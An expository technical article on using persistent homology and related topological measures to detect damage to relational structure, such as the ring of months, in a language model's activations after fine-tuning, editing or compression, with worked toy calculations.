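# Topological methods for detecting structural damage in a model's internal representations

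## Relational structure in activations and how an update can damage it

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of data, including whether a set of points falls into separate clumps, closes into a loop or surrounds a cavity. Its best-known tool, persistent homology, records which of these features appear and vanish as the distance within which points are joined grows. Researchers also apply such tools to artificial neural networks. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) found more work on the networks' internal activity than on their wiring, outputs or training.

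Developers could use topological methods to check a trained language model after modifying it. They often train a model further, correct facts in it, or compress it, and any of these can disturb knowledge they meant to leave intact, such as the order of the months. If the model represents that knowledge as a shape, a tool that measures shape might detect the loss. Whether it can do so reliably is an open question, and much of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a loss.

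### From activations to point clouds

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and passes the result through a simple function. Training sets the weights. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Language models read text as tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces one activation per token. An activation has 768 entries in BERT base, a small, early language model, and thousands in current models.

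An activation of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, and the activations that many inputs produce at the same layer form a point cloud. Researchers who want one point per concept usually average the activations for each concept. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each day of the week into sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and used the mean activation for each day.

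An update is any change to the weights of a trained model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new, usually narrower data. Knowledge editing aims to change one stored fact without affecting the rest, unlearning tries to remove something the model knows, and compression stores the weights less precisely or removes some of them. All of these can move activations. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that, averaged over 16 models, rounding to 8 bits shifted the representations by 1.4 to 5.3 per cent, depending on the measure, and rounding to 4 bits shifted them by 4.2 to 9.7 per cent. In one small model, SmolLM-135M, instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) shifted them by 13 to 28 per cent. Some movement is therefore normal, and movement alone is not enough to identify damage.

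### Months on a ring

Relational structure is the pattern of relations among concepts (order, cycle, hierarchy, grouping) as reflected in the positions of their activations. For example, February lies close to January and March and far from August. A concept's position relative to others is much more informative than its position alone. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) argues that language models encode relations between distant subjects through the arrangement of concepts, without a separate direction for each relation.

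The days of the week and the months of the year are the best-studied case. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, broke the activations of two small models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, into recurring components and grouped the components that pointed in similar directions. Some groups contained the days or the months, in calendar order around a circle. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows both rings in two-dimensional projections from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The paper also shows a ring of this kind breaking up after knowledge edits.

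*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the ring of months to word counts. How often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. The paper proves that a simple model which learns word vectors from such counts will place the months on a closed loop, with coordinates that are sines and cosines of the date. Large language models match this prediction well. Years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve instead, and a linear readout recovers the latitude and longitude of cities. The ring survived in word vectors even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words vary with the time of year.

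A real loop bends well out of a single plane, because besides the pair of coordinates that goes round once a year, it has a pair that goes round twice, another that goes round three times, and so on. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, the pair that goes round *n* times has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²*n*²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades with the interval. Whatever the value of σ, the second pair has more than half the amplitude of the first.

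Distance along the ring correlates with the model's behaviour. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how the similarity of two activations may encode the shortest path between two concepts along such a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) measured the link in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the distance along the ring between two weekdays or two months with the difference between the model's output probabilities when one or the other is the right answer. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances it fell to 0.89 and 0.53, which is a concern for any method that starts from those distances.

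Researchers usually test whether the model also uses the ring by training a linear probe on its activations. The probe is a linear classifier or regression that tests whether a property can be read from them. If a weighted sum of an activation's entries predicts the month on new examples, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form.

Engels and colleagues trained a probe of this kind to map each activation to its month's position on a circle. They then replaced that position with another month's, set the rest of the activation to an average, and let the model continue running. In early layers, this shifted the answer to problems like "Four months from January is" almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from the other month. The model therefore uses the position on the circle to identify the month.

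A model that represents the months as a ring may not use that ring to do month arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14, largely with 28 neurons that it also uses for plain sums, and then converts 14 to February. Using probes, they found no ring for the answer at layer 18, where the model does the addition; one appeared only between layers 22 and 25. GPT-2 also has the rings, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 10 of 144 month problems, compared with 143 for Llama 3 8B.

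### Twelve months and three changes

A simplified ring lets us try every tool on the same data. Month number *k* is at the point (cos 2π*k*/12, sin 2π*k*/12), so the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Two months that are *j* steps apart on the ring are separated by a distance of 2 sin(π*j*/12): 0.52 for neighbours, 1 for months two steps apart, and 2 for opposite months such as March and September. Twelve separate points are a fair approximation of the ring in a model's activations, since Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday ring behaves like seven discrete states, with little evidence that the model uses the stretches in between.

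Suppose an update (a) rotates the whole ring by a quarter turn, (b) swaps March and September, or (c) moves July to the centre.

| Change | Distance moved, all months together | Pairwise distances that change, of 66 | Calendar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quarter turn | 16.97 | 0 | Intact |
| (b) March and September swap | 4.00 | 16 | March lies between August and October, September between February and April |
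| (c) July at the centre | 1.00 | 9 | July is equally far from every other month |

The swap and July's move to the centre both destroy relations between months. The swap increases the distance between February and March from 0.52 to 1.93. At the centre, July has no neighbours, and its position no longer places it between June and August. The quarter turn keeps every month's neighbours at the same distances, although it moves the points more than four times as far in total as the swap does.

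Rotating the activations leaves the model's output unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate for the rotation. Let *h* be an activation, *Q* a rotation and *W* the weights of the next layer. If an update turns *h* into *Qh* and *W* into *WQ*ᵀ, the next layer computes *WQ*ᵀ*Qh*, which equals *Wh*. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this property to rotate a model's activations and make compression to 4 bits easier. Some models contain a normalisation step, LayerNorm, that subtracts the mean of the entries and so singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step must be rewritten before the argument applies.

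All this assumes that the next layer's weights rotate to match. If they still fit the old orientation, the layer will process January as April, and every month will come out three months late. The relations among the months are intact, and a single rotation would repair the fault, but the model fails until someone applies it. Likewise, *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) shows that separately trained networks can place the same data at nearly the same mutual distances but in different orientations, so that a component built for one network does not work in the other.

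Real drift involves more than rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Correcting for rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and the rest needed a correction that also stretched the space.

### Damage is narrower than change

Structural damage is the loss of relational structure that the model used and that the update was not meant to remove. Both conditions are necessary. GPT-2 can do almost no month arithmetic, so losing its ring of months would hardly affect that ability. If a developer edits a model to swap March and September, the swap is intended and does not count as damage.

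Even a change in the distances between activations does not prove damage. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks with two linear layers, where the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible *Q*, including one that stretches and squashes the hidden activations. In one example, the hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly. The same hidden activations can also support different functions. Trained language models probably have less freedom than this, since Braun and colleagues also found that a network which has to withstand noise in its weights must adopt representations that fit the task. Still, if an update squeezed the ring of months into an ellipse and the next layer compensated, the update would have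 done no damage.

A model's behaviour can also change long before its internal structure does. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The other three soon fell from half of the models' output to almost nothing. Yet the models still represented the dropped expansions as equivalent to the kept ones, and could use them when they appeared in the context. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training, as random jitter in the weight updates accumulated.

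They saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model all but stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to degrade only after that. At step 50, a test of outputs would have correctly shown the loss of French, while a good measure of structure should have correctly shown that the representations were still intact.

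### What a reliable detector must do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics for measures of difference between representations. A measure should have sensitivity, responding to changes that affect what the network can do, and specificity, ignoring changes that do not. For the twelve months, a detector has to flag the swap and the fall of July and ignore the quarter turn. It should also ignore shifts of the whole ring, which are common. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text mostly moves all seven weekdays together and preserves their arrangement.

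Popular measures have lacked either specificity or sensitivity. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. A variant of canonical correlation analysis was not specific enough, because it put the seventh layers of two such models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, was not sensitive enough. Ding and colleagues deleted the directions of variation in BERT's last layer one by one, smallest first, and the change measured by CKA did not exceed the difference between two random starts until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

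False alarms need a separate limit because a detector is run many times. An engineer who checks 100 groups of concepts in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B runs 3,200 tests after every update. A false-alarm rate of one per cent, which would be respectable in a single test, then produces about 32 alarms when nothing is wrong. Ding and colleagues' comparison with random restarts offers one way to set a threshold. It shows how large the score gets when nothing important has changed, so that only scores above that level are counted.

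The last requirement is agreement with an independent measure of lost ability. Ding and colleagues collected many representations, scored how well each served some function, and checked whether those farther from the best one scored worse. On one set of models, where the function was performance on unfamiliar data, no distance measure did statistically better than chance. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, takes its ground truth either from differences in the models' predictions or from differences the experimenter built in. The three changes to the ring are of the second kind.

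For a real model, it is hard to choose a measure of damage to check the detector against. A model can fail the 144 month problems with its ring intact, for example if the ring rotates by 90 degrees and the next layer doesn't change to match. A probe avoids this problem, but it reads the same activations as the detector it is supposed to check. Measuring how well the model relearns may be the best compromise. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data before the representations had begun to degrade, the bilingual model recovered it immediately. When they did so after degradation had set in, the model relearned French much less well.

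## How persistent homology turns activations into a barcode

Persistent homology handles two of the three changes to the ring of months correctly. The barcode stays the same after the quarter turn and changes when July moves to the centre. But it doesn't detect the swap of March and September, because it is computed from the distances between points and doesn't use their labels.

### Inputs, layer, token and distance

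Testing the ring of months takes only twelve points, one per month, but most work on language models uses much larger clouds, in which each point is a whole prompt. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through fine-tuning with clouds of 250 prompts. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that contained hidden instructions from an attacker, in samples of 4,096. Unlike the ring of months, a loop among thousands of prompts usually has no obvious meaning, and Fay and colleagues did not try to interpret theirs.

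The researcher also has to pick a token and a layer. Both teams used the last token, reasoning that the model has combined information from the whole prompt by that point. When Malhotra and colleagues used the last 16 tokens instead, most of the differences between training objectives disappeared. In Mistral 7B, the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 to 1 out of 30, on a test that they treat as exploratory. The layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ring for the answer to a month problem appears only in the later layers.

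The next step is to compute the distance between every pair of points, which for twelve months means 66 distances. All later steps use only these distances. The usual choice is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. In *HOLE*, a tool for visualising activations, Athreya and Rosen (2025) prefer cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, arguing that networks encode meaning mainly in an activation's direction.

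One drawback of cosine distance for detecting damage is that it depends on where the origin is. If an update shifts the whole ring by 3 units at right angles to its plane, the straight-line distances between months stay the same, but every cosine distance shrinks to a tenth of its former value. Cosine distance is also undefined for July at the centre of the unshifted ring, because a point at the origin has no direction. The calculations below therefore use straight-line distance.

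### Growing the complex

The method now draws an edge between any two points whose distance is at most ε, and gradually increases ε from 0. Three points that all have edges to one another get a filled triangle, four get a solid tetrahedron, and so on. The result at each ε is the Vietoris-Rips complex. Formally, for a point cloud *X* with distance *d*, it consists of every non-empty subset σ of *X* in which *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε for all *x* and *y* in σ. As ε grows, the complex gains pieces and never loses any.

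H0 describes the connected components of the complex, which are groups of linked points with no edges between groups. H1 describes its loops, which are closed paths of edges that the triangles do not fill in. The barcode has one bar for each component or loop, running from the value of ε at which it appears to the value at which it disappears.

At any given ε we can count the loops by hand. The number of independent closed paths in a network is its edges minus its points plus its components. Some of these paths are boundaries of triangles, or combinations of such boundaries, and they do not count as holes. The number left over is the number of loops. For the twelve months it goes like this:

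| Joining distance | Months joined | Edges | Independent closed paths | Filled by triangles | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.518 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.518 | Neighbours | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.000 | Up to two steps apart | 24 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 1.414 | Up to three steps apart | 36 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 1.732 | Up to four steps apart | 48 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

At 0.518 all the neighbouring months join at once, so eleven of the twelve components vanish and the loop appears. The triangles that form at 1.000 and 1.414 only thicken the ring. The three sides of a triangle that surrounds the centre cover all twelve steps between them, so at least one side must span four steps or more. The first such triangles, like January, May and September, appear at 2 sin(π/3) = 1.732, and the loop vanishes.

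The barcode of the intact ring therefore has eleven finite H0 bars from 0 to 0.518, a twelfth H0 bar that never ends because one component always remains, and one H1 bar from 0.518 to 1.732. The loop's persistence is 1.214.

The loop's birth reflects the widest gap between neighbouring points, while its death reflects the size of the ring. Kim and Jung (2022), in *Exact multi-parameter persistent homology of time-series data*, give the barcode of a complete circle of radius 1, with no gaps between its points. Its loop begins at 0 but still ends at 1.732. The underlying theorem comes from *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (2015), which measures distance along the circle and finds that the loop lasts until ε reaches a third of the circumference. If an update doubled the size of the ring, the birth and death would both double, and the ratio of birth to death would stay at 0.299.

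Distance along the ring gives a longer bar than straight-line distance. It also best matched the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on weekdays and months. Athreya and Rosen approximate it by the length of the shortest path through a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours per month, months four steps apart are a distance of 4 × 0.518 = 2.071 from each other, and the loop's bar runs from 0.518 to 2.071.

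Barcodes from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same scale. Some authors report the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points, which halves every number here. A related construction, the Čech complex, fills a triangle only when the balls around its three corners share a point. In this complex, the loop lasts until the balls reach the centre, at a joining distance of 2.

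### H0 is single-linkage clustering

The H0 part of the barcode records the merges in single-linkage clustering, a much older method. Single-linkage clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Each merge ends one H0 bar, at the distance between those two members. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) concludes that H0 is equivalent to single-linkage clustering and that persistent homology generalises clustering.

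A quick way to get the same H0 deaths is to find a minimum spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm does this by going through the pairs of points from closest to farthest and keeping an edge only if it connects two groups that are still separate. Each edge it keeps merges two components, so its length is the death of an H0 bar. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) states this as a theorem. The points may have several minimum spanning trees (on the ring, any eleven of the twelve neighbour edges form one), but *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that the edge lengths of any one of them give the finite H0 deaths.

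*Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves that *n* distinct points always give *n* H0 bars, all starting at 0, with exactly one that never ends. The number of H0 bars is therefore just the number of points. H0 also can't distinguish a ring from a line. Twelve months spaced 0.518 apart along a straight line give eleven bars that end at 0.518, just as the ring does. An update could therefore cut the ring between December and January and straighten it without changing H0, and the loss of the ring would appear only in H1.

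Athreya and Rosen, whose tool uses only H0, accept that H0 holds "essentially the same information" as the tree diagram of single-linkage clustering. Every H0 bar starts at 0, so a merge's persistence equals its height in the tree diagram. The diagram therefore already provides the measure of a merge's importance that they claim as one advantage of the topological version. Ordinary clustering software would find the same groups of concepts, such as animals and vehicles. In persistent homology, only H1 and higher dimensions add information that clustering doesn't provide.

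### The barcodes of the three changes

| Change | Finite H0 bars | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | Eleven end at 0.518 | 0.518 to 1.732 |
| (a) Quarter turn | Eleven end at 0.518 | 0.518 to 1.732 |
| (b) March and September swap | Eleven end at 0.518 | 0.518 to 1.732 |
| (c) July at the centre | Ten end at 0.518, one at 1.000 | None |

The quarter turn and the swap produce the same barcode because both leave the twelve points in the same twelve places and differ only in which month sits where. Of the 12! = 479,001,600 ways to assign the months to these places, only 24 keep the calendar order, twelve in each direction. Every assignment has the same barcode as the intact ring, so this test cannot detect whether a model has scrambled its months among these places.

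This is a serious flaw in a detector of structural damage, and it follows from the method's design rather than from noise or sample size. As Athreya and Rosen note, a barcode or any summary of it discards the link between a feature and the labelled points that make it up. Their tool keeps the link by showing which labelled points belong to each cluster. The same is possible for loops because, as Ballester and colleagues explain, each bar has a representative cycle, a particular closed path that appears with it. On the intact ring, the path at 0.518 runs January, February, March, April. After the swap it runs January, February, September, April, so anyone who reads the names will see the damage. However, a loop usually has many possible representatives, and software picks one more or less arbitrarily, although the ideal ring has only one at 0.518.

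Moving July to the centre changes the barcode considerably. The other eleven months form an open chain at ε = 0.518. At ε = 1.000, June and August join, which closes the chain into a loop. July is at distance 1 from every other month, so it joins all of them at the same ε, and every edge between two other months forms a filled triangle with July. The loop therefore appears and vanishes at the same ε, which gives a bar of length zero.

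July's presence in the middle does more to destroy the loop than its absence from the ring. If we delete July, the remaining months still form a loop from 1.000 to 1.732, with a persistence of 0.732. If all twelve months stay in place and we add a thirteenth point at the centre, the loop vanishes at 1.000 instead of 1.732, and its persistence falls from 1.214 to 0.482. A careless choice of inputs, such as including a word whose activation is near the average of the months, could therefore shorten the loop as much as real damage.

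Whether the loop disappears completely also depends on July landing exactly in the plane of the ring. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a month displaced from the ring will probably end up outside that plane. If July is 0.5 above the centre, it is 1.118 from the other months, and a short-lived loop remains from 1.000 to 1.118. A detector needs to measure how much two barcodes differ, because one that looks only for the total disappearance of a loop could miss this damage.

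### Measuring the difference between two barcodes

The standard distances work by matching bars. Each bar in one barcode either pairs with a bar in the other or stays unmatched. Pairing a bar from *b* to *d* with one from *b*′ to *d*′ costs the larger of |*b* − *b*′| and |*d* − *d*′|. An unmatched bar costs half its length, (*d* − *b*)/2, which is the price of shrinking it to nothing. Each distance then uses the matching that makes its own total as small as possible:

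- The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost in the matching.
- The *q*-Wasserstein distance combines all the costs *c*ᵢ as (Σ *c*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/*q*).

If a hundred bars each shift by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01, while the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1. Wasserstein distance therefore picks up many small changes, whether or not they are meaningful. Malhotra and colleagues used Wasserstein distance with *q* = 2 to measure how much the barcodes changed between successive checkpoints of a training run. The best-known stability theorem uses the bottleneck distance and guarantees that small movements of the points change a barcode only slightly.

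When July moves to the centre, both distances are 0.482 for H0, where one bar has grown from 0.518 to 1.000. For H1 they are 0.607, half the length of the lost loop's bar. Some software instead uses the straight-line distance between bars plotted as points (birth, death), which gives 0.859 for the lost loop. All of these distances are 0 for the quarter turn and the swap.

Many studies skip the matching and reduce each barcode to a few numbers. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of the finite bars, and maximum persistence is the length of the longest. For H0, total persistence equals the length of the minimum spanning tree. When July moves to the centre, this length rises from 5.69 to 6.18, although the ring has lost a member. For H1, total and maximum persistence both fall from 1.214 to 0.

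Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars. If ℓᵢ is the length of bar *i* and *p*ᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ is its share of the total, the entropy is

*E* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is highest when all the bars are equally long, and low when a few long bars dominate. The eleven equal H0 bars of the intact ring give ln 11 = 2.398. With July at the centre, the entropy is 2.373, one per cent lower. H1 entropy is even less sensitive to the damage, because it is 0 both before and after the ring loses its only loop. A single bar makes up the whole total, so *p* = 1 and *E* = 0 however long the bar is, and with no bars the sum is also 0.

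Both of the language-model studies used a longer barcode summary of 41 numbers. Fay and colleagues started with five quantities: the deaths of the H0 bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the H1 bars. They took the mean, minimum, first quartile, median, third quartile, maximum and standard deviation of each, which gives 35 numbers. The other six are total persistence, the number of bars and persistence entropy, each for H0 and for H1. An ordinary classifier can take this list as input, but not the barcode itself.

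The 41 numbers overlap considerably. Every sample in this study had the same number of points, so the number of H0 bars is constant and the total persistence of H0 is a fixed multiple of the mean H0 death. The mean length of the H1 bars is their mean death minus their mean birth. Fay and colleagues dealt with this overlap by dropping features that correlated strongly with ones they had kept. Malhotra and colleagues report using the same summary, but their appendix describes a different mix of 19 numbers for H0, 21 for H1 and the ratio between the two counts of bars. The two papers' results therefore cannot be compared directly feature by feature.

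The 41-number summary suits point clouds with hundreds of bars but works poorly for the twelve calendar months. With only one loop, the mean, minimum, quartiles and maximum of each H1 quantity are equal. When July is at the centre, there are no H1 bars, so 28 of the 41 numbers are undefined. For a small set of concepts, it is simpler to look at the barcode itself.

### Zigzag persistence

Ordinary persistent homology takes one layer and varies the joining distance. Zigzag persistence, in the form that Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied to language models, fixes the joining rule and follows features from one layer to the next. At each layer it links every point to its *k* nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and fills in the triangles and higher pieces as before. This gives one complex per layer, *K*₁,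 *K*₂, *K*₃ and so on. Neither of two adjacent complexes need contain the other, so the method inserts between them the pieces that they share:

*K*₁ ⊇ *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ⊆ *K*₂ ⊇ *K*₂ ∩ *K*₃ ⊆ *K*₃ …

A loop counts as the same loop in both layers if it persists through the pieces they share. The births and deaths in the resulting barcode are layer numbers.

Gardinazzi and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B with twelve prompts of the form "Four months from January is", one for each month, and *k* = 2. The tokens for the month in the question formed a lasting loop from layer 5 to layer 14. The last tokens, where the model produces its answer, formed another from layer 21 to layer 32. Checking only layer 18 would probably have missed both loops.

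Zigzag persistence finds the pieces that two complexes share, which requires matching each point in one to the same point in the other. This matching is a more important advantage here than tracking layers, because when we compare the same layer before and after an update, the method can detect that March and September have changed places. With *k* = 2, the intact ring has twelve edges. Only eight of them remain after the swap, too few to close the ring, so the old loop ends and a new one begins. After a quarter turn, all twelve edges remain and the loop continues. July's move to the centre is harder to classify, because July is then equally far from every other month and its two nearest neighbours depend on how the software breaks ties.

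Gardinazzi and colleagues studied only finished models and suggested tracking changes during training as future work. The method would also miss some changes, because a rule based on nearest neighbours ignores distances. If an update shrank the ring of months to a tenth of its size, every month would keep the same two neighbours and the zigzag barcode would not change.

### Mapper

Mapper produces a graph instead of a barcode. According to Ballester and colleagues, it needs four inputs: a dataset, a filter function that assigns one or two numbers to each point, a set of overlapping ranges that cover those numbers, and a clustering algorithm. For each range, Mapper clusters the points whose filter values fall within it and draws a node for each cluster. Because the ranges overlap, two clusters can share a point, and Mapper then draws an edge between their nodes.

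For the months, we can use the horizontal coordinate as the filter, with the ranges −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, and cluster months that are less than 0.6 apart. April to August form one cluster in the left range, and October to February form one in the right. The middle range has two clusters, February to April and August to October. Each middle cluster shares one month with the left cluster and one with the right, so the graph is a ring of four nodes. With July at the centre, the ring breaks between June and August, and July becomes a separate node. The swap doesn't change the shape of the graph, but it puts September in a node with February and April.

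So Mapper shows where the damage is, which a barcode cannot do. Athreya and Rosen describe two tools that apply Mapper to neural networks. TopoAct draws a graph of one layer's activations, and TopoBERT has shown how fine-tuning rearranges the representations of words in BERT. But the graph depends on the filter, the ranges and the clustering rule. With a clustering threshold of 1.1 instead of 0.6, July, at the centre, would join the two middle clusters into one, and the graph would be a chain of three nodes. June and August would share a node, so the graph would not show the gap between them. Ballester and colleagues also cite experiments on network outputs in which Mapper produced too many tiny components to be useful. A person still has to look at the graph, so Mapper is poorly suited to a check that might run 3,200 times after every update.

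## Comparing the same concepts before and after an update

A barcode doesn't record which point is which, so it stays the same when March and September change places. When we compare a model with its updated version, we can tell which points correspond. A developer can give both versions the same prompts and take the activation of the same token at the same layer, so every month has one activation from before the update and one from after. A paired comparison uses this matching. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines most measures of similarity between networks this way, with both models getting the same inputs and row *i* of each table of activations belonging to input *i*.

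The developer also has to choose which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of transformation that a measure may treat as harmless, from reordering the neurons to any invertible linear map plus a shift. Canonical correlation analysis ignores all six, which makes it useless for a small set of concepts. Twelve activations with thousands of entries each are almost certainly linearly independent, so some invertible linear map will carry them to any other twelve such activations, and the analysis would give the swap a perfect score. Distances are a safer starting point because rotations, reflections and shifts preserve them, but most linear maps do not.

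### Pairwise-distance distortion

The simplest paired measure subtracts one distance matrix from the other. If *D*₀ holds the distances between the months before the update and *D*₁ the distances after it, the distortion is

*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Nishi and colleagues use *R* on models after knowledge edits.

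For the intact ring, ‖*D*₀‖ is 16.97. After the swap, the norm of the difference is 6.37, so *R* = 0.375. When July moves to the centre, the norm of the difference is 3.04, so *R* = 0.179. The quarter turn doesn't change any distances, so *R* = 0.

The matrix *D*₁ − *D*₀ also shows where the damage is. With July at the centre, July's row contains all nine changed distances, and no other month's row contains more than one.

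The main weakness of *R* is that it counts growth as damage. If the ring doubles in size, *R* is 1, although the months keep their order and proportions. Growth of 37.5 per cent gets the same score as the swap. Multiplying *D*₁ by the single factor that brings it closest to *D*₀ before subtracting fixes this, so that a uniformly enlarged ring scores 0. The swap then scores 0.369 and July at the centre 0.176, both almost the same as before.

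### CKA and representational similarity analysis

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. In its usual linear form, it subtracts the average activation from each cloud, takes the dot product of every pair of activations, and compares the resulting matrices *K* (before) and *L* (after):

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each read as one long list. It equals 1 when the clouds differ only by a rotation, a shift or a change of overall size. The score is 0.556 for the swap and 0.927 for July at the centre. For a real model with far more dimensions than months, the choice of estimator also matters, and Klabunde and colleagues cite work recommending a bias-corrected version.

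Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, ranks every pair of inputs by similarity in each cloud and correlates the two rankings. With straight-line distances and Spearman's rank correlation, the correlation across the 66 pairs of months is 0.504 for the swap and 0.865 for July at the centre. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) proposes a topological extension that replaces the distance matrix with summaries that put less weight on exact geometry, and tests it on simulations and brain scans.

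### Representation Topology Divergence

Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) compares how the points join up in the two clouds. It starts from a third matrix, min(*D*₀, *D*₁), which keeps each pair's smaller distance. At a joining distance ε, two months have an edge in this combined cloud if they are within ε of each other before or after the update.

*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) explains the construction, which computes an ordinary barcode for an enlarged set of points containing two copies of every month and one extra point. The distances among these points are set so that features already present in *D*₀ cancel out. The resulting cross-barcode has a bar for each feature, such as a merger of two groups or a loop, that exists in the combined cloud but not yet in *D*₀. RTD(*D*₀, *D*₁) is the total length of the bars, and the usual score is its average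 with RTD(*D*₁, *D*₀).

At ε = 0.518, the old ring links February to March and March to April, while the new ring links February to September and September to April. The combined cloud has all four edges, which form a closed path that neither ring contains. It has 16 edges among 12 months, so it has 16 − 12 + 1 = 5 independent loops. One is the old ring, and the other four each get a bar. These bars all end at 1.000, when March and September each gain edges to four more months and triangles fill the loops. RTD for the swap is therefore 4 × 0.482 ≈ 1.929 in both directions.

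When July moves to the centre, RTD differs between the two directions. It is 0 when measured from the old ring, because the new positions add no merger or loop that the old ring lacks. When measured from the new cloud, it has two bars, each running from 0.518 to 1.000. One reflects July's links to June and August, and the other reflects the closed ring. The new cloud has neither at that scale. The bars' total length is 0.965, and the average of the two directions is 0.482.

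### Comparing spanning trees

RTD is slow to compute, so Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, proposed a version that keeps the mergers and drops the loops. Mergers correspond to the edges of a minimum spanning tree, so the total length of the bars reduces to a subtraction:

RTD-lite(*D*₀, *D*₁) = MST(*D*₀) − MST(min(*D*₀, *D*₁)),

where MST is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. For the swap this is 0 in both directions. The old ring, the new ring and the combined cloud all have a tree of eleven edges of length 0.518. RTD detected the swap only through loops, which are exactly what the faster version leaves out. For July at the centre, RTD-lite is 0 in one direction and 0.482 in the other.

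Wang and Hu solve this problem with max(*D*₀, *D*₁), in which two months are close only if they are close both before and after the update. Their symmetric version is

SRTD-lite = MST(max(*D*₀, *D*₁)) − MST(min(*D*₀, *D*₁)).

After the swap, only eight pairs of months are neighbours in both rings. They form two chains, April to August and October to February, and March and September are in neither. The chains join at 1.000. March and September each join only at 1.414, through June or December, which are three steps from both months before and after the swap. The tree for the maximum therefore has length 8 × 0.518 + 1.000 + 2 × 1.414 = 7.970. The tree for the minimum has length 5.694, so SRTD-lite is 7.970 − 5.694 = 2.276. The two longest bars belong to March and September, so the barcode also shows which months moved.

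SRTD-lite detects any scrambling of the months among the twelve places. Every arrangement except the 24 that keep the calendar order breaks at least two of the twelve neighbour pairs. At 0.518, the maximum then has at least two separate pieces, which can't join before 1.000, so the score is at least 0.482. The score is exactly 0.482 for July at the centre and for the mildest scramble, which swaps two neighbouring months.

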